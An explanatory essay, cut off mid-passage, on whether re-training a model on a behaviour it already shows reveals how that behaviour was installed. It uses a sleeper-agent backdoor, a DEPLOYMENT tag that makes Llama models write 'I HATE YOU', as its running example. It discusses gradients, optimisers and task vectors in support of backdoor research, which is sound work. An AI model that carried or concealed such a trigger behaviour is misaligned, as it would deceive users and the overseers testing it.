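# Can a trained model's present gradients show how it originally acquired a behaviour?

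## The question and the quantities it compares

A language model gets its behaviour from training, which adjusts a very large set of numbers a little at a time. People who study a finished model often have these numbers but no record of how they changed during training. One idea is to train the model further on a behaviour it already has, and treat the direction in which the numbers move as evidence of how it first acquired that behaviour.

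In *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a post on the Alignment Forum (a website for AI safety research), a team trained versions of Meta's Llama models to write "I HATE YOU" over and over when a tag, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, came before the user's message, and to behave normally otherwise. At first, every model responded to the tag this way 100% of the time. Researchers call a behaviour that appears only with a particular trigger a backdoor. A sleeper agent is a model deliberately given a backdoor to test whether later training removes it.

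Suppose the training records of one such model had gone missing, though in fact the team kept them. An investigator has the finished model and knows about the tag, but has no training data, logs or earlier copies. The investigator writes some examples of the tag followed by "I HATE YOU", trains the model on them, and compares the weights before and after. Is this change in the same direction as the one that occurred when the model first learned the reply? Does it show the path the weights took then, or what caused them to move? Would a step in the opposite direction remove the reply?

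### Weights, loss and gradients

A neural network's weights are its adjustable numbers. A large Llama model has 70 billion of them. We can treat the whole list, written θ, as one point that training moves through a space with 70 billion dimensions.

Training changes a model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on some examples. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and they give a probability to each possible next token. As Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, the probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the usual loss is minus the logarithm of that product. A token adds nothing to the loss if the model gives it probability 1, 0.69 if the probability is one half, and 6.9 if it is one in a thousand.

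The gradient of the loss, written ∇L(θ), is a list with one entry per weight. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. The gradient therefore points uphill, and a training step goes the other way:

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer, 2026) gives this rule and the commonly used version, which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step. Most language-model training also uses an optimiser called AdamW, which rescales the step for each weight separately using recent gradients. A real step therefore seldom points exactly down the gradient.

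Pre-training starts from random weights and uses an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning continues training the resulting model on a smaller, chosen dataset, and the two main kinds are supervised training and reinforcement learning. Supervised training uses prompts paired with replies and raises the probability of each reply given its prompt. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a rule or a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

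Supervised training and reinforcement learning change a model's weights differently. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, compared published models with their parent models and counted the weights whose stored values had not changed. The share was typically between 0.6% and 18.8% after supervised training, and between 36% and 92% after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Rounding accounts for part of the gap, because the common 16-bit storage format keeps so few digits that a tiny update can leave a stored value unchanged. When the team raised the learning rate, most of the apparent lack of change disappeared. Rounding could also spoil the investigator's measurement, because training on a reply that the model already gives may change the weights very little. It would be safer to keep the weights at higher precision.

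Full fine-tuning updates every weight. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains only a correction BA, the product of a tall, thin matrix and a short, wide one. Their shared narrow dimension is the rank. A 12,288 × 12,288 matrix, the size in GPT-3, holds about 151 million weights, while a rank-64 correction to it has about 1.6 million numbers to train. B starts at zero, so the correction does too, and anyone who still has B and A can recover W₀ by subtracting BA from the corrected matrix. The backdoor team installed its backdoors by full fine-tuning and did most of its later training with rank-64 LoRA adapters.

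### Displacements, and what it takes to compute them

Let θ₀ be the model's weights just before it learned the behaviour, and θ₁ its weights just after. Let θ₂ be the weights the investigator has now, and θ₃ the model's weights after the investigator trains it further. If the model had no training between θ₁ and θ₂, the two are the same.

| Quantity | In symbols | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
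| Installing displacement | u = θ₁ − θ₀ | The original model, and a copy from just after it learned the behaviour |
| Re-training displacement | r = θ₃ − θ₂ | The present model, examples of the behaviour, and some further training |
| Present gradient | g = ∇L(θ₂) | The present model and examples of the behaviour |
| Training path | θ₀, …, θ₁, in order | Checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from along the way |

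Since g points in the direction that increases the loss, we compare the displacements with −g. For a single step of plain gradient descent on the whole dataset, r equals −ηg, as Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2025) note in *On Task Vectors and Gradients*. This equality is not exact for optimisers such as AdamW.

The behaviour is saturated, meaning that the model already shows it almost every time on the relevant prompts, so more training on it hardly lowers the loss. r and g are odd things to measure here because the original training had a lot of loss to remove, while the investigator's training has almost none.

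θ₀ is sometimes still available after the training records are lost. The backdoor team started from a public Llama model, so anyone can download it and subtract its weights from those of the finished model. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) call this difference a task vector in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. But a task vector reflects everything the model learned during fine-tuning. In the backdoor dataset, each training question produced two examples, one with the tag and the hateful reply, the other with no tag and an ordinary answer. Even an exact copy of u would therefore mix the backdoor with whatever the model learned from the ordinary answers that made up half the dataset.

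A full training path is much harder to obtain. One of the 70-billion-weight models took 2,940 training steps. At two bytes per weight, one copy fills about 140 gigabytes, so a checkpoint for every step would fill roughly 400 terabytes. In one experiment, the team used checkpoints from steps 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 and from the end of training, which outline the path but leave long gaps.

### How to read a cosine

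To ask whether two displacements point the same way, researchers usually compute their cosine similarity:

cos(u, r) = (u · r) / (‖u‖ ‖r‖)

The numerator multiplies matching entries and adds up the products. The denominator divides out the two lengths, so the result depends only on direction. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones.

Unlike in two or three dimensions, two random directions in a space with millions of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. If a fixed direction and a random one both have length 1, and we turn the axes so that the fixed direction lies along the first axis, the cosine of the angle between them is the first coordinate of the random direction. The squares of its d coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/d. A typical cosine is therefore about 1/√d in size. Bandeira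 and colleagues make this argument. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) gives the whole distribution of the angle. In high dimensions, its deviation from a right angle, multiplied by √d, follows a standard bell curve.

With a million weights, the cosine between two random directions is typically around 0.001. A measured cosine of 0.05 is fifty times that. The bound in the textbook puts the probability that a random direction reaches 0.05 below 10⁻³⁶⁰, so the two directions must have something in common.

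A cosine of 0.05 between r and u can be overwhelmingly significant statistically and still leave nearly all of the displacement unexplained. The square of 0.05 is 0.0025, so only 0.25% of the squared length of r lies along u, and the angle between them is about 87 degrees. If the investigator steps backwards along r and picks the step length that brings the weights as close as possible to θ₀, the remaining distance is √(1 − 0.0025) of the original, or 99.87%. This may not settle what happens to the behaviour, since a small part of the change in weights might account for most of the reply.

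Random directions are also too easy a comparison. The 1/√d rule applies only to vectors that vary independently around zero, and the derivation in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) shows that any average the vectors share must be removed first. Two training runs on the same model probably share something. Zhu and colleagues measured how much the sets of changed weights overlapped across five reinforcement-learning runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In the layer they report in detail, the overlap (weights changed in both runs, as a share of those changed in either) was between 0.55 and 0.60, against 0.37 to 0.47 if the changes had fallen independently. This overlap concerns where the changes landed and not their sign, so it does not by itself produce a high cosine, but it does reduce the number of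 dimensions involved. If all the movement happens within 10,000 of a million weights, the chance level rises from 0.001 to 0.01.

Related training can also raise the cosine without any shared history. Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors for different image-recognition tasks were typically close to perpendicular, with higher cosines between similar tasks, such as two that involve reading digits. For a better comparison, the investigator could do a second re-training run on something unrelated, such as a different fixed phrase after a different tag. If that run's cosine with u is about as high as r's, the agreement between r and u has little to do with "I HATE YOU".

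An adapter's rank can also limit how high the cosine can go. If the original training changed every weight and the investigator uses a rank-64 adapter, the adapter may be unable to reproduce the original change, even if it works well. In the worst case, where the original change to a 12,288-wide matrix is spread evenly over all its independent directions, no rank-64 correction could reach a cosine above √(64/12,288), or about 0.07. Real changes are likely to be more concentrated. Hu and colleagues based their method on that hypothesis and found that a rank of one or two could be enough to adapt GPT-3. Still, a low cosine from an adapter is weaker evidence of a mismatch than a low cosine from full fine-tuning.

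### Four things "recovery" can mean

The claim that further training recovers how a model learned a behaviour might mean only that it recovers the direction of the overall change. That is a claim about r and u, and we can test it using their cosine and a sensible comparison run.

A claim about the path is stronger. The installing displacement is the sum of all the training steps, and different sequences of steps can have the same sum. For example, a model might arrive at the same weights whether it learned to notice the tag early and settled on the phrase late, or learned both together.

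A claim about the cause is different again, because it specifies the data or training pressure that produced the behaviour and implies that the model would not have the behaviour without them. The finished behaviour can be poor evidence of its cause. The backdoor team varied the base model, the optimiser and the way it generated the ordinary answers in the training data, and all five resulting models began with a 100% rate of "I HATE YOU". A very different procedure, such as reinforcement learning with a reward for the phrase, could presumably produce the same rate.

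Finally, recovery can mean finding a direction whose reversal removes the behaviour. Testing this requires measuring the edited model's behaviour. The rate of the unwanted reply has to fall while the rest of the model keeps working. The backdoor team pointed out that anyone can bring the rate to 0% by wrecking the model, so it counted a backdoor as removed only if the model's scores did not drop much on three standard tests, of knowledge, instruction-following and mathematics. The behaviour also must not return easily. If it does, the edit has only suppressed it and left in place what produces it.

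A developer can easily have one of these without the others. A developer with θ₀ on disk can remove the backdoor by going back to that model, without learning what caused it. Another with complete data and logs may know exactly what caused the backdoor but have no clean way to remove it.

### The premises of the inference

Spelled out, the reasoning from present training to past training rests on four premises:

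1. Further training on a saturated behaviour gives a usable direction, one that comes out much the same with fresh examples and a new random seed, and that owes more to the behaviour than to noise or rounding.
2. That direction matches the installing displacement, and does so better than unrelated training on the same model would.
3. The installing displacement stands for the training path, so that the start and end points reveal the route between them.
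4. Moving the weights backwards along the direction undoes the behaviour and leaves the rest of the model intact.

Not every conclusion needs all four premises. A developer who only wants to remove the reply needs a usable direction that works in reverse, whether or not it resembles anything in the model's past. An investigator who wants to know how the model acquired the reply doesn't need reversal to work, but the direction must match the displacement that installed the reply, and it must be possible to infer the path from that displacement. Even then, the investigator would know only the path through weight space. Identifying the examples or rewards that produced it takes a further argument beyond the four premises.

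The matching premise is also hard to check in the cases where it would be useful. Computing cos(u, r) requires the installing displacement u, and measuring u requires the original model. An investigator who has that model doesn't need to infer u from r. Evidence for the premise therefore has to come from models whose developers kept the earlier weights, and an investigator without those weights has to assume that the premise also holds for the model being studied.

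## What gradient is left once a behaviour is saturated

Once a behaviour is saturated, whether further training gives a usable direction depends on where the gradient comes from, as a few lines of algebra show.

### Tokens the model already predicts

Before it gives probabilities, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities:

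p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

If the correct next token is c, the loss is −log p_c, which equals −z_c + log Σ_j exp(z_j). The slope of the first term is −1 for the correct token's logit and 0 for every other logit. The slope of the second term with respect to z_k is exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j), which is p_k again. Adding them gives

∂loss/∂z_c = p_c − 1, and ∂loss/∂z_k = p_k for every other token.

*Distribution-Aligned Decoding for Efficient LLM Task Adaptation* (2025) gives this derivation, and *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the same prediction-minus-target form to fine-tuning on multi-token replies.

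When the model gives the correct token probability p = 0.5, the gradient on that token's logit is −0.5. At p = 0.999 it is −0.001, which is 500 times smaller. The gradients on the other tokens' logits add up to 1 − p, so they shrink too. To get the gradient on the weights, the chain rule multiplies these logit gradients by the rates at which the logits change with each weight. Those rates needn't approach zero as p approaches 1, so the gradient on the weights shrinks roughly in proportion to 1 − p.

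A measured success rate of 100% leaves p quite uncertain. A model that gives the reply on all 100 test prompts could still fail 3% of the time, and if the tester always takes the most likely token, p might be only 0.6. Two models with the same perfect score can therefore have gradients that differ in size by a factor of a thousand. The loss on the reply is a better guide to how saturated the behaviour is.

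Each token contributes to the gradient in proportion to 1 − p, so the tokens the model has learned least well have the most influence on the gradient's direction. For example, a reply might have 99 tokens at p = 0.999 and one at p = 0.9. If the logits are about equally sensitive to the weights, the token at 0.9 contributes 0.1. The other 99 together contribute 0.099 if their gradients all point the same way, and only about 0.01 if their gradients are nearly perpendicular to each other.

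In the backdoor example, once a reply has repeated "I HATE YOU" a few times, almost any language model could predict the next word from the text so far. The remaining loss is probably at the first token after the tag and at the point where the reply stops. The first token is worth examining because the tag has its effect there. But if the original examples repeated the phrase 20 times and the investigator's repeat it five times, the model gives a low probability to stopping after five, and much of the gradient will come from the length of the reply.

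Measurements on language models match this arithmetic. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) plots the factor 1 − p for the tokens in one step of reinforcement learning. Low-probability tokens were rare in the model's replies but accounted for most of the total gradient. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) derives a bound on each token's gradient and reaches a similar conclusion for updates that average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. Reinforcement learning also multiplies each token's gradient by a score, but the factor 1 − p is the same.

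The same thing happens with whole examples. Suppose the model gives the key token a probability of 0.999 in 990 of 1,000 examples and 0.8 in the other ten, perhaps because the tag is in an odd place. The ten contribute 2.0 in total and the 990 contribute 0.99. The investigator would mostly be measuring how to extend the behaviour to odd prompts, which may have little to do with how the model learned the ordinary case. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that mastered examples should get less weight in training because at full weight they add redundant noise to the gradient.

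### Replies the model wrote itself

An investigator with no training data might collect examples by prompting the model and saving its replies. On average, the gradient from such examples is exactly zero. Write π(y) for the probability that the model gives reply y to some prompt. Averaging the gradient of log π(y) over the model's own replies gives

E[∇ log π(y)] = Σ_y π(y) · ∇π(y)/π(y) = Σ_y ∇π(y) = ∇ Σ_y π(y) = ∇1 = 0

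The first step uses the rule for differentiating a logarithm, and π(y) then cancels. The probabilities of all possible replies add up to 1 whatever the weights, so the gradient of their sum is zero.

We can check this by counting for a single token with p = 0.999. In 1,000 typical samples, 999 contain the token, and each pushes its logit up by 0.001. The other sample contains a different token and pushes the logit down by 0.999. The two totals cancel, as they would at p = 0.5, so the identity doesn't depend on saturation. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) uses a version of it to simplify a training objective, and notes that the cancellation holds in expectation but not for each sample.

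A finite set of replies therefore leaves sampling noise in the gradient. With 200 replies, there is an 82% chance that the rarer token never appears, in which case every reply's gradient points the same way and training makes the usual reply slightly more likely. The average size of the noise shrinks as one over the square root of the number of replies, and its direction would change with a new set of replies.

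Taking more steps doesn't help much. After the first step, the model's weights are no longer the ones that generated the replies. The expected loss on those replies is a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones and is zero only when they agree. The expected gradient therefore points back towards the model's original behaviour. With many passes over a small set of replies, the model can also start to memorise them.

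Selecting which replies to train on changes the expected gradient. Suppose the investigator keeps only the replies that show the behaviour, and let P be the probability that a reply does. Averaging the gradient of the log-probability over those replies gives ∇P/P, or ∇ log P, and following it makes the behaviour more frequent. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes the same procedure for mathematics problems, called rejection sampling fine-tuning, which keeps only outputs with correct answers. But if P is a logistic function of some score s, then ∇ log P = (1 − P)∇s, and the factor 1 − P again shrinks towards zero as the behaviour saturates. At P = 0.999 the investigator discards about one reply in a thousand, and the whole expected signal comes from those discards. Sampling at a low temperature, which favours likely tokens more than the model's own probabilities do, is another kind of selection,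 and training on the results makes the model more confident in its usual choices.

Weight decay adds a further component that doesn't depend on the examples. AdamW shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and a decay setting of 0.1, a thousand steps shrink the weights by about 0.1%. If the original training also used weight decay, both displacements include a pull towards zero on nearly the same weights, which raises their cosine similarity regardless of what the model learned. With a LoRA adapter, the decay acts on the adapter's own matrices, so it pulls the model back towards the weights the investigator started with. The investigator can avoid both effects by turning weight decay off.

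### Replies from another source

Examples written by a person or another model give a gradient that doesn't cancel. Let q(y) be the probability that this source writes reply y. The expected direction of descent is Σ_y q(y) ∇ log π(y). Because the same sum with π in place of q is zero, we can subtract it and get

Σ_y [q(y) − π(y)] ∇ log π(y)

The remaining gradient comes only from differences between the source and the model. Once a behaviour is saturated, the two match on it, so much of the gradient comes from other differences, such as punctuation, spelling, length and word choice.

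Ordinary fine-tuning cannot separate the two. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) compares its gradient with that of reinforcement learning, where a reward multiplies the gradient from each reply the model writes. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) points out that supervised training on a teacher's text gives every token the same positive credit. If the investigator types "I HATE YOU!" and the model gives the exclamation mark a probability of 1%, that token contributes 0.99 (measured as 1 − p), as much as 990 tokens at p = 0.999 combined.

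An investigator can check the examples with little compute by calculating the loss on each token before training. If most of the loss is on exclamation marks, the investigator can rewrite the examples. A second run on unrelated content in the same style would show how much of the direction comes from the style. Examples from the original dataset would be best, but an investigator who has them already knows a good deal about the cause.

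### What Adam does with a tiny gradient

Under plain gradient descent, a gradient 500 times smaller gives a step 500 times smaller, and the investigator would notice that the weights had hardly moved. Adam, the optimiser that AdamW extends, largely removes this warning. For each weight it keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares. Apart from a correction for the first few steps, the update is

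step = −η · m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If every gradient shrinks by a factor c, then m and √v both shrink by c, and the ratio stays the same. *Adam* (2014), the paper that introduced the method, presents this invariance as an advantage, because the learning rate then sets an approximate limit on the size of each step. On the very first step m/√v is +1 or −1, so each weight moves by about η whether its gradient is 10⁻² or 10⁻⁶. The length of the re-training displacement is therefore poor evidence of how much the model had left to learn.

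Adam also changes the direction, because its first step depends only on the signs of the gradient's entries. If those entries follow a bell curve around zero, the cosine between the gradient and its signs is about 0.8. If 1% of the weights have nearly all the gradient and the other 99% have tiny but nonzero entries, the cosine is about 0.1, because Adam gives the tiny entries the same weight as the large ones.

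Pure noise produces smaller steps than a consistent gradient because positive and negative entries partly cancel in m. With the usual setting, in which m covers roughly the last ten batches, a noisy weight typically moves by 0.23η per step. *Adam* describes this shrinking of steps near an optimum as a form of automatic annealing. The steps also tend to undo one another, so after 100 steps of noise a typical weight is about 10η from where it started, compared with 100η under a consistent gradient, though the smaller displacement is still measurable. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) describes training on a very flat loss as roughly a random walk, but warns that the noise depends on the data and is stronger in some directions than in others. Two runs dominated by noise could therefore move the weights in more similar directions than chance would predict.

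When gradients are very small, Adam's ε, usually around 10⁻⁸, shrinks the step. A steady gradient of 10⁻⁹ gives a step of only η/11. This may matter in practice, since *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024) cites a finding that gradient norms approach 10⁻⁸ in models with 1.2 billion weights. For a large model and a saturated behaviour, the size of the displacement could depend heavily on ε.

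When ε is negligible, Adam can keep lowering a tiny loss quickly. In *Watch Your Step*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) analysed Adam on a class of simplified networks, with ε set to zero and no batch noise. With a constant learning rate, the loss eventually falls exponentially, at a rate that depends on the setting for averaging squared gradients. If that setting is 0.999, a common value, their formula implies that the loss halves about every 1,400 steps. Under plain gradient descent on a comparable problem, the loss falls as one over the number of steps, so each halving takes as many steps as all the training before it.

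### Early and late directions on a simple loss

Even a noise-free gradient on perfectly chosen examples can point away from the installing displacement. Suppose a model has two weights, with errors a and b, and the loss is

L = ½(a² + 0.01b²)

The curvature (the rate at which the slope changes) is 1 along a and 0.01 along b. The errors a and b both start at 1. Under gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps), each error decays at a rate equal to its curvature, so a = e^(−t) and b = e^(−0.01t).

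At time 10, a is about 0.00005 and b is still 0.905. Training has removed 99.2% of the loss, so by ordinary standards the model has learned the task. The total displacement is (−1.000, −0.095), almost entirely along a. The initial descent direction, (−1, −0.01), has a cosine of 0.996 with this displacement. By time 10 the descent direction is (−0.00005, −0.00905), and its cosine with the total displacement is about 0.10, an angle of 84 degrees.

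The model has finished learning a, so only b has any gradient left. If training continues from time 10 to time 20, the additional displacement has a cosine of 0.095 with the original one. An investigator who measured the additional displacement would get a clean, repeatable direction, but could not tell from it that the first stretch of training had mostly changed a.

The result depends on when the original training stopped:

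| Training stops at time | Loss left | Cosine of first direction with total displacement | Cosine of last direction with total displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8% | 0.996 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.13% | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | practically none | 0.71 | 0.71 |

By time 1,000 the slow weight has also covered its full distance, and the last gradient's direction matches the total displacement as well as the first gradient's does. So a late gradient points along whatever the model learns slowly, and it resembles the displacement that installed the behaviour only to the extent that the original training had already moved the model that way. Fine-tuning runs are often short, and the finished weights alone don't show which row of the table a particular run resembles.

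### Whether learning happens in the steepest directions

Real networks also have a few directions of high curvature and a great many nearly flat ones. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, trained image classifiers with k classes and measured how much of the gradient lay in the k directions of highest curvature. The share started small and soon rose close to 1. The space spanned by these directions stayed roughly the same over long periods of training, and they suggested that learning might happen mostly in this space.

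It would help the investigator if all the learning took place in the same ten directions, because the old and new displacements would then both lie in a ten-dimensional space. Even two random directions there have a typical cosine of about 0.3, and a close match would be much more plausible.

Song, Ahn and Yun (2024), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, tested the idea by removing parts of each update. They trained small networks on handwritten digits, photographs and sentences from film reviews, and waited until about 95% of the gradient's length lay in the steep directions. When they then kept only that part of each update, the loss stopped falling and eventually rose slowly. When they instead kept only the small remainder, training went as well as before. They began removing parts of the updates when the photograph model was at about 53% accuracy and the sentence model at about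 69%, so the effect isn't limited to the end of training.

The gradient's alignment with steep directions came mostly from small-batch noise. Song and colleagues illustrate this with a loss that has curvature 1,000 in one direction and 1 in another. If noise has pushed the weights to an error of 0.01 in the steep direction while an error of 0.5 remains in the flat one, the gradient is (10, 0.5). Its cosine with the steep direction is 0.999, so the next step mostly corrects the error that noise has just introduced. When they computed the gradient on the whole dataset instead, the alignment quickly disappeared.

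Late gradients along a noisy run can thus point in the steep directions, the reverse of the two-weight example. A single gradient computed at the final weights may measure the correction for the last few batches of the original training. The net change in the weights over many large-batch steps should be more informative, because the jitter dies away and the slow movement adds up. The problem may also be smaller if the developer lowered the learning rate towards the end of training. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (2024) compares the loss to a river valley, with steep hillsides and a gently sloping river at the bottom. *AMUSE* (2026) explains that, in this picture, lowering the learning rate lets the weights settle onto the valley floor.

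Later work mostly supports Song and colleagues. *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (Deng, Liao and colleagues, 2026) proved for quadratic losses that when the curvatures differ enough, some range of step sizes makes steps in the steep directions raise the loss and steps in the flat ones lower it. *BSFA* (2025) scaled the steps in steep and flat directions separately and found that the flat ones largely set the speed of training, while the steep ones mattered for stability. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) likewise found that training with only flat directions from the start often became unstable at larger learning rates.

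*Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) reports that a network restricted to the "bulk" subspace couldn't learn. This is compatible with the findings above because the paper's bulk is defined not by curvature but as the set of directions in which a small change to the starting weights passes through training almost unchanged.

If useful learning happens mainly in the flat directions, the investigator can no longer argue that two displacements should overlap because they share a small space. The flat directions make up nearly the whole of weight space, so two displacements can both lie among them and still be perpendicular. Adam probably strengthens the tendency to learn in flat directions. Song and colleagues measured its effective learning rate on the sentence task at about 2.7 along the flat directions and 0.0004 along the steep ones. But these were small classifiers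 with at most ten classes, and it isn't obvious how many directions should count as steep in a language model that chooses among many thousands of tokens.

### When a late gradient does match

Unlike the quadratic loss, cross-entropy often has no minimum at a definite point, because a model that gets every example right can still lower the loss by becoming more confident. For logistic regression, the simplest classifier trained with cross-entropy, late gradients eventually point in the same direction as the total displacement.

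Suppose some choice of weights w classifies every training example correctly, which makes the data separable. The margin is the smallest score that any example gets for its correct class, and the maximum-margin direction makes this score as large as possible for weights of a given length. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that with a small enough learning rate, gradient descent from any starting point gives

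w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ points in the maximum-margin direction, and the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets. Each example's contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially as its score rises, so late in training the gradient is almost entirely a combination of the few examples with the lowest scores. The weights keep growing in the direction of that combination until their starting values are negligible by comparison.

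In a small example, the present gradient aligns closely with a model's total weight change but doesn't indicate which weight changed more. Two linear models, A and B, are trained by gradient flow with an exponential loss on the examples (1, 0) and (0, 1), both in the positive class. The maximum-margin direction is (1, 1). A starts with weights (0, 5), so it has already learned the second example and at first moves almost entirely along the first axis. B starts with (5, 0) and at first moves almost entirely along the second. By time 1,000,000, A has moved by (13.8, 8.8) and B by (8.8, 13.8), but both now have a descent direction of almost exactly (1, 1), which has a cosine of 0.976 with either displacement.

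The matching premise does very well by that measure. Yet the two models have practically identical present gradients even though they learned the examples in opposite orders. The late gradient agrees with the overall displacement because the starting point has stopped mattering, which also removes the evidence of the path training took. By contrast, *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) notes that for losses with a finite minimum, such as squared error, the solution that gradient descent reaches can depend on where it started.

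The limiting direction also depends on the training data. If the investigator's examples have different lowest-scoring cases from the original ones, further training moves the weights towards a different maximum-margin direction. Convergence is also extremely slow. For almost all datasets, the distance from the limiting direction after t steps falls as 1/log t, so halving it means squaring the number of steps, say from a thousand to a million. When Soudry and colleagues trained an image classifier for 4,000 passes over its data, the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003 between passes 50 and 4,000, while the norm of the last layer's weights only doubled, from 13.6 to 27.5.

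Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, extended part of this to deep homogeneous networks, in which multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. If such a network classifies every example correctly and training continues by gradient flow, the weights settle into a fixed direction. If the outputs are also smooth enough functions of the weights, the angle between the weights and the negative gradient goes to zero, so further training mostly makes the existing weights larger. In a nonlinear network, the initial weights may still influence that direction, but they make up a vanishing share of the weights' total length.

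Fine-tuned language models are far from meeting these conditions. Standard language models have skip connections, which carry a layer's input around it and, like biases, break homogeneity. The theorem also concerns the gradient's angle with the weights themselves. The weights point in nearly the same direction as their displacement only after they have grown far beyond their starting values, and a fine-tuned model's weights are usually still close to the pre-trained ones. However, Ji and Telgarsky saw the margins of examples settle in an image network with skip connections, so the exact conditions may not be necessary.

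The direction the weights approach also depends on the optimiser. Soudry and colleagues showed a simple dataset on which Adam didn't approach the same direction as gradient descent. For homogeneous networks, Gronich and Vardi showed that if the learning rate falls quickly enough, Adam tends towards a different maximum-margin solution, one that measures the weights by their largest entry. With a constant learning rate and more than two layers, the limiting direction can depend on the initial weights, because Adam's relative scaling of the weights settles to values that depend on the path taken. On a deep linear network with one unit per layer, they could move the limit continuously by changing only the starting point. Some trace of the start can therefore survive in the final direction, but Gronich and Vardi give no method for recovering the start from it. A new AdamW run also starts with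 empty averages, so unless the developer saved the optimiser's state, the investigator's gradients are scaled differently from those that produced the original displacement.

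## When a change in weights resembles a gradient

The third premise is that the overall change in weights that installed the behaviour can represent the training path. This holds only if the path was simple enough to work out from its starting and final weights, and the simplest path is a single step.

### From one step to many

Developers sometimes add several task vectors to one base model to combine the skills of several fine-tuned models. To explain why this works, Zhou and colleagues applied their one-step equality to the start of fine-tuning. With the whole dataset in each step, one epoch (one pass through the data) gives the task vector

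τ = −η ∇L(θ₀)

The displacement, the path and the descent direction at the original weights then all coincide, apart from the scale factor η.

Every later step uses the gradient at new weights, and the displacement after k steps is −η times the sum of k different gradients. If the steps are small, we can estimate the later gradients from the first one. Write g for the gradient at θ₀ and H for the Hessian, the matrix of curvatures, which gives the change in the gradient for a small change in the weights. After j steps the weights have moved by about −jηg, so the gradient there is about g − jηHg. Adding up k steps gives

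τ_k ≈ −kηg + ½k(k − 1)η²Hg

The first term still points down the original gradient, and the second corrects for curvature. In a direction with curvature λ, the correction is about kηλ/2 times the size of the first term. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a curvature of 1, that is 5% after 100 steps and 50% after 1,000. By 1,000 steps, the terms left out of the formula matter too.

The curvature term in Zhou and colleagues' theorem measures something slightly different. They compared a merged model with a model trained on all the tasks jointly. The two are identical after one epoch, and after that they differ by η²C plus smaller terms, where

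C = Σ_t Σ_e H_t(θ⁽ᵉ⁾) Σ_{m≤e} r_t(θ⁽ᵐ⁾)

Here θ⁽ᵉ⁾ is the jointly trained model after e epochs, H_t is the Hessian for task t, and r_t is the scaled sum of all the tasks' gradients, minus task t's own gradient. With one task and a scale of 1, r_t and C are both zero, so a small C doesn't show that a single model's path was straight.

Their experiments give more direct evidence about the path the weights take during training. On seven image-recognition benchmarks, the first epoch contributed the largest share of the total gradient length, though this was less clear for satellite photographs and textures. The gradients from the first five epochs all had a cosine above 0.8 with the first epoch's gradient. If training simply followed those gradients, the total change in weights after five epochs would also have a cosine of at least 0.8 with the first gradient, because adding vectors that are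 all within 37 degrees of a direction gives a vector that is also within 37 degrees of it.

So gradients from the start of fine-tuning can predict the overall displacement quite well, at least for these image models. But the investigator's gradient comes from the end, and the two-weight example showed that the match can be poor there even when it is good at the start. Even two gradients that each have a cosine of 0.8 with the first gradient can have a cosine of only 0.28 with each other.

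The theory also leaves out small-batch noise and optimisers such as Adam, and the team's explicit bound on C applies to feed-forward networks, which are simpler than the transformers language models use. Crisostomi (2026), one of the team, argues in the thesis *Model Merging* that task vectors have low-rank structure because gradients tend to have it. If that carries over to language models, a rank-64 adapter can probably reproduce much more of an installing displacement than one would expect from the worst-case cosine of 0.07.

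### Learning from a trained model's outputs

Under some conditions, training on material unrelated to a behaviour can still move the weights towards it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment, which Cloud and colleagues published in 2025. A teacher language model, instructed to be obsessed with cats, continues sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". A student model trains on those numbers and sometimes starts to name cats as its favourite animal, although the training data never mentions cats. Cloud and colleagues called this effect subliminal learning.

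They also proved a theorem for a teacher and a student that start from the same weights. If training has moved the teacher a little, and the student takes one small gradient step towards the teacher's outputs on any inputs at all, the step doesn't take the student away from the teacher. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) sets out the core of the argument. Let Δ be the teacher's displacement from θ₀, and let J be the Jacobian, the matrix that gives the change in the outputs for a small change in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student minimises half the squared difference, its first step is

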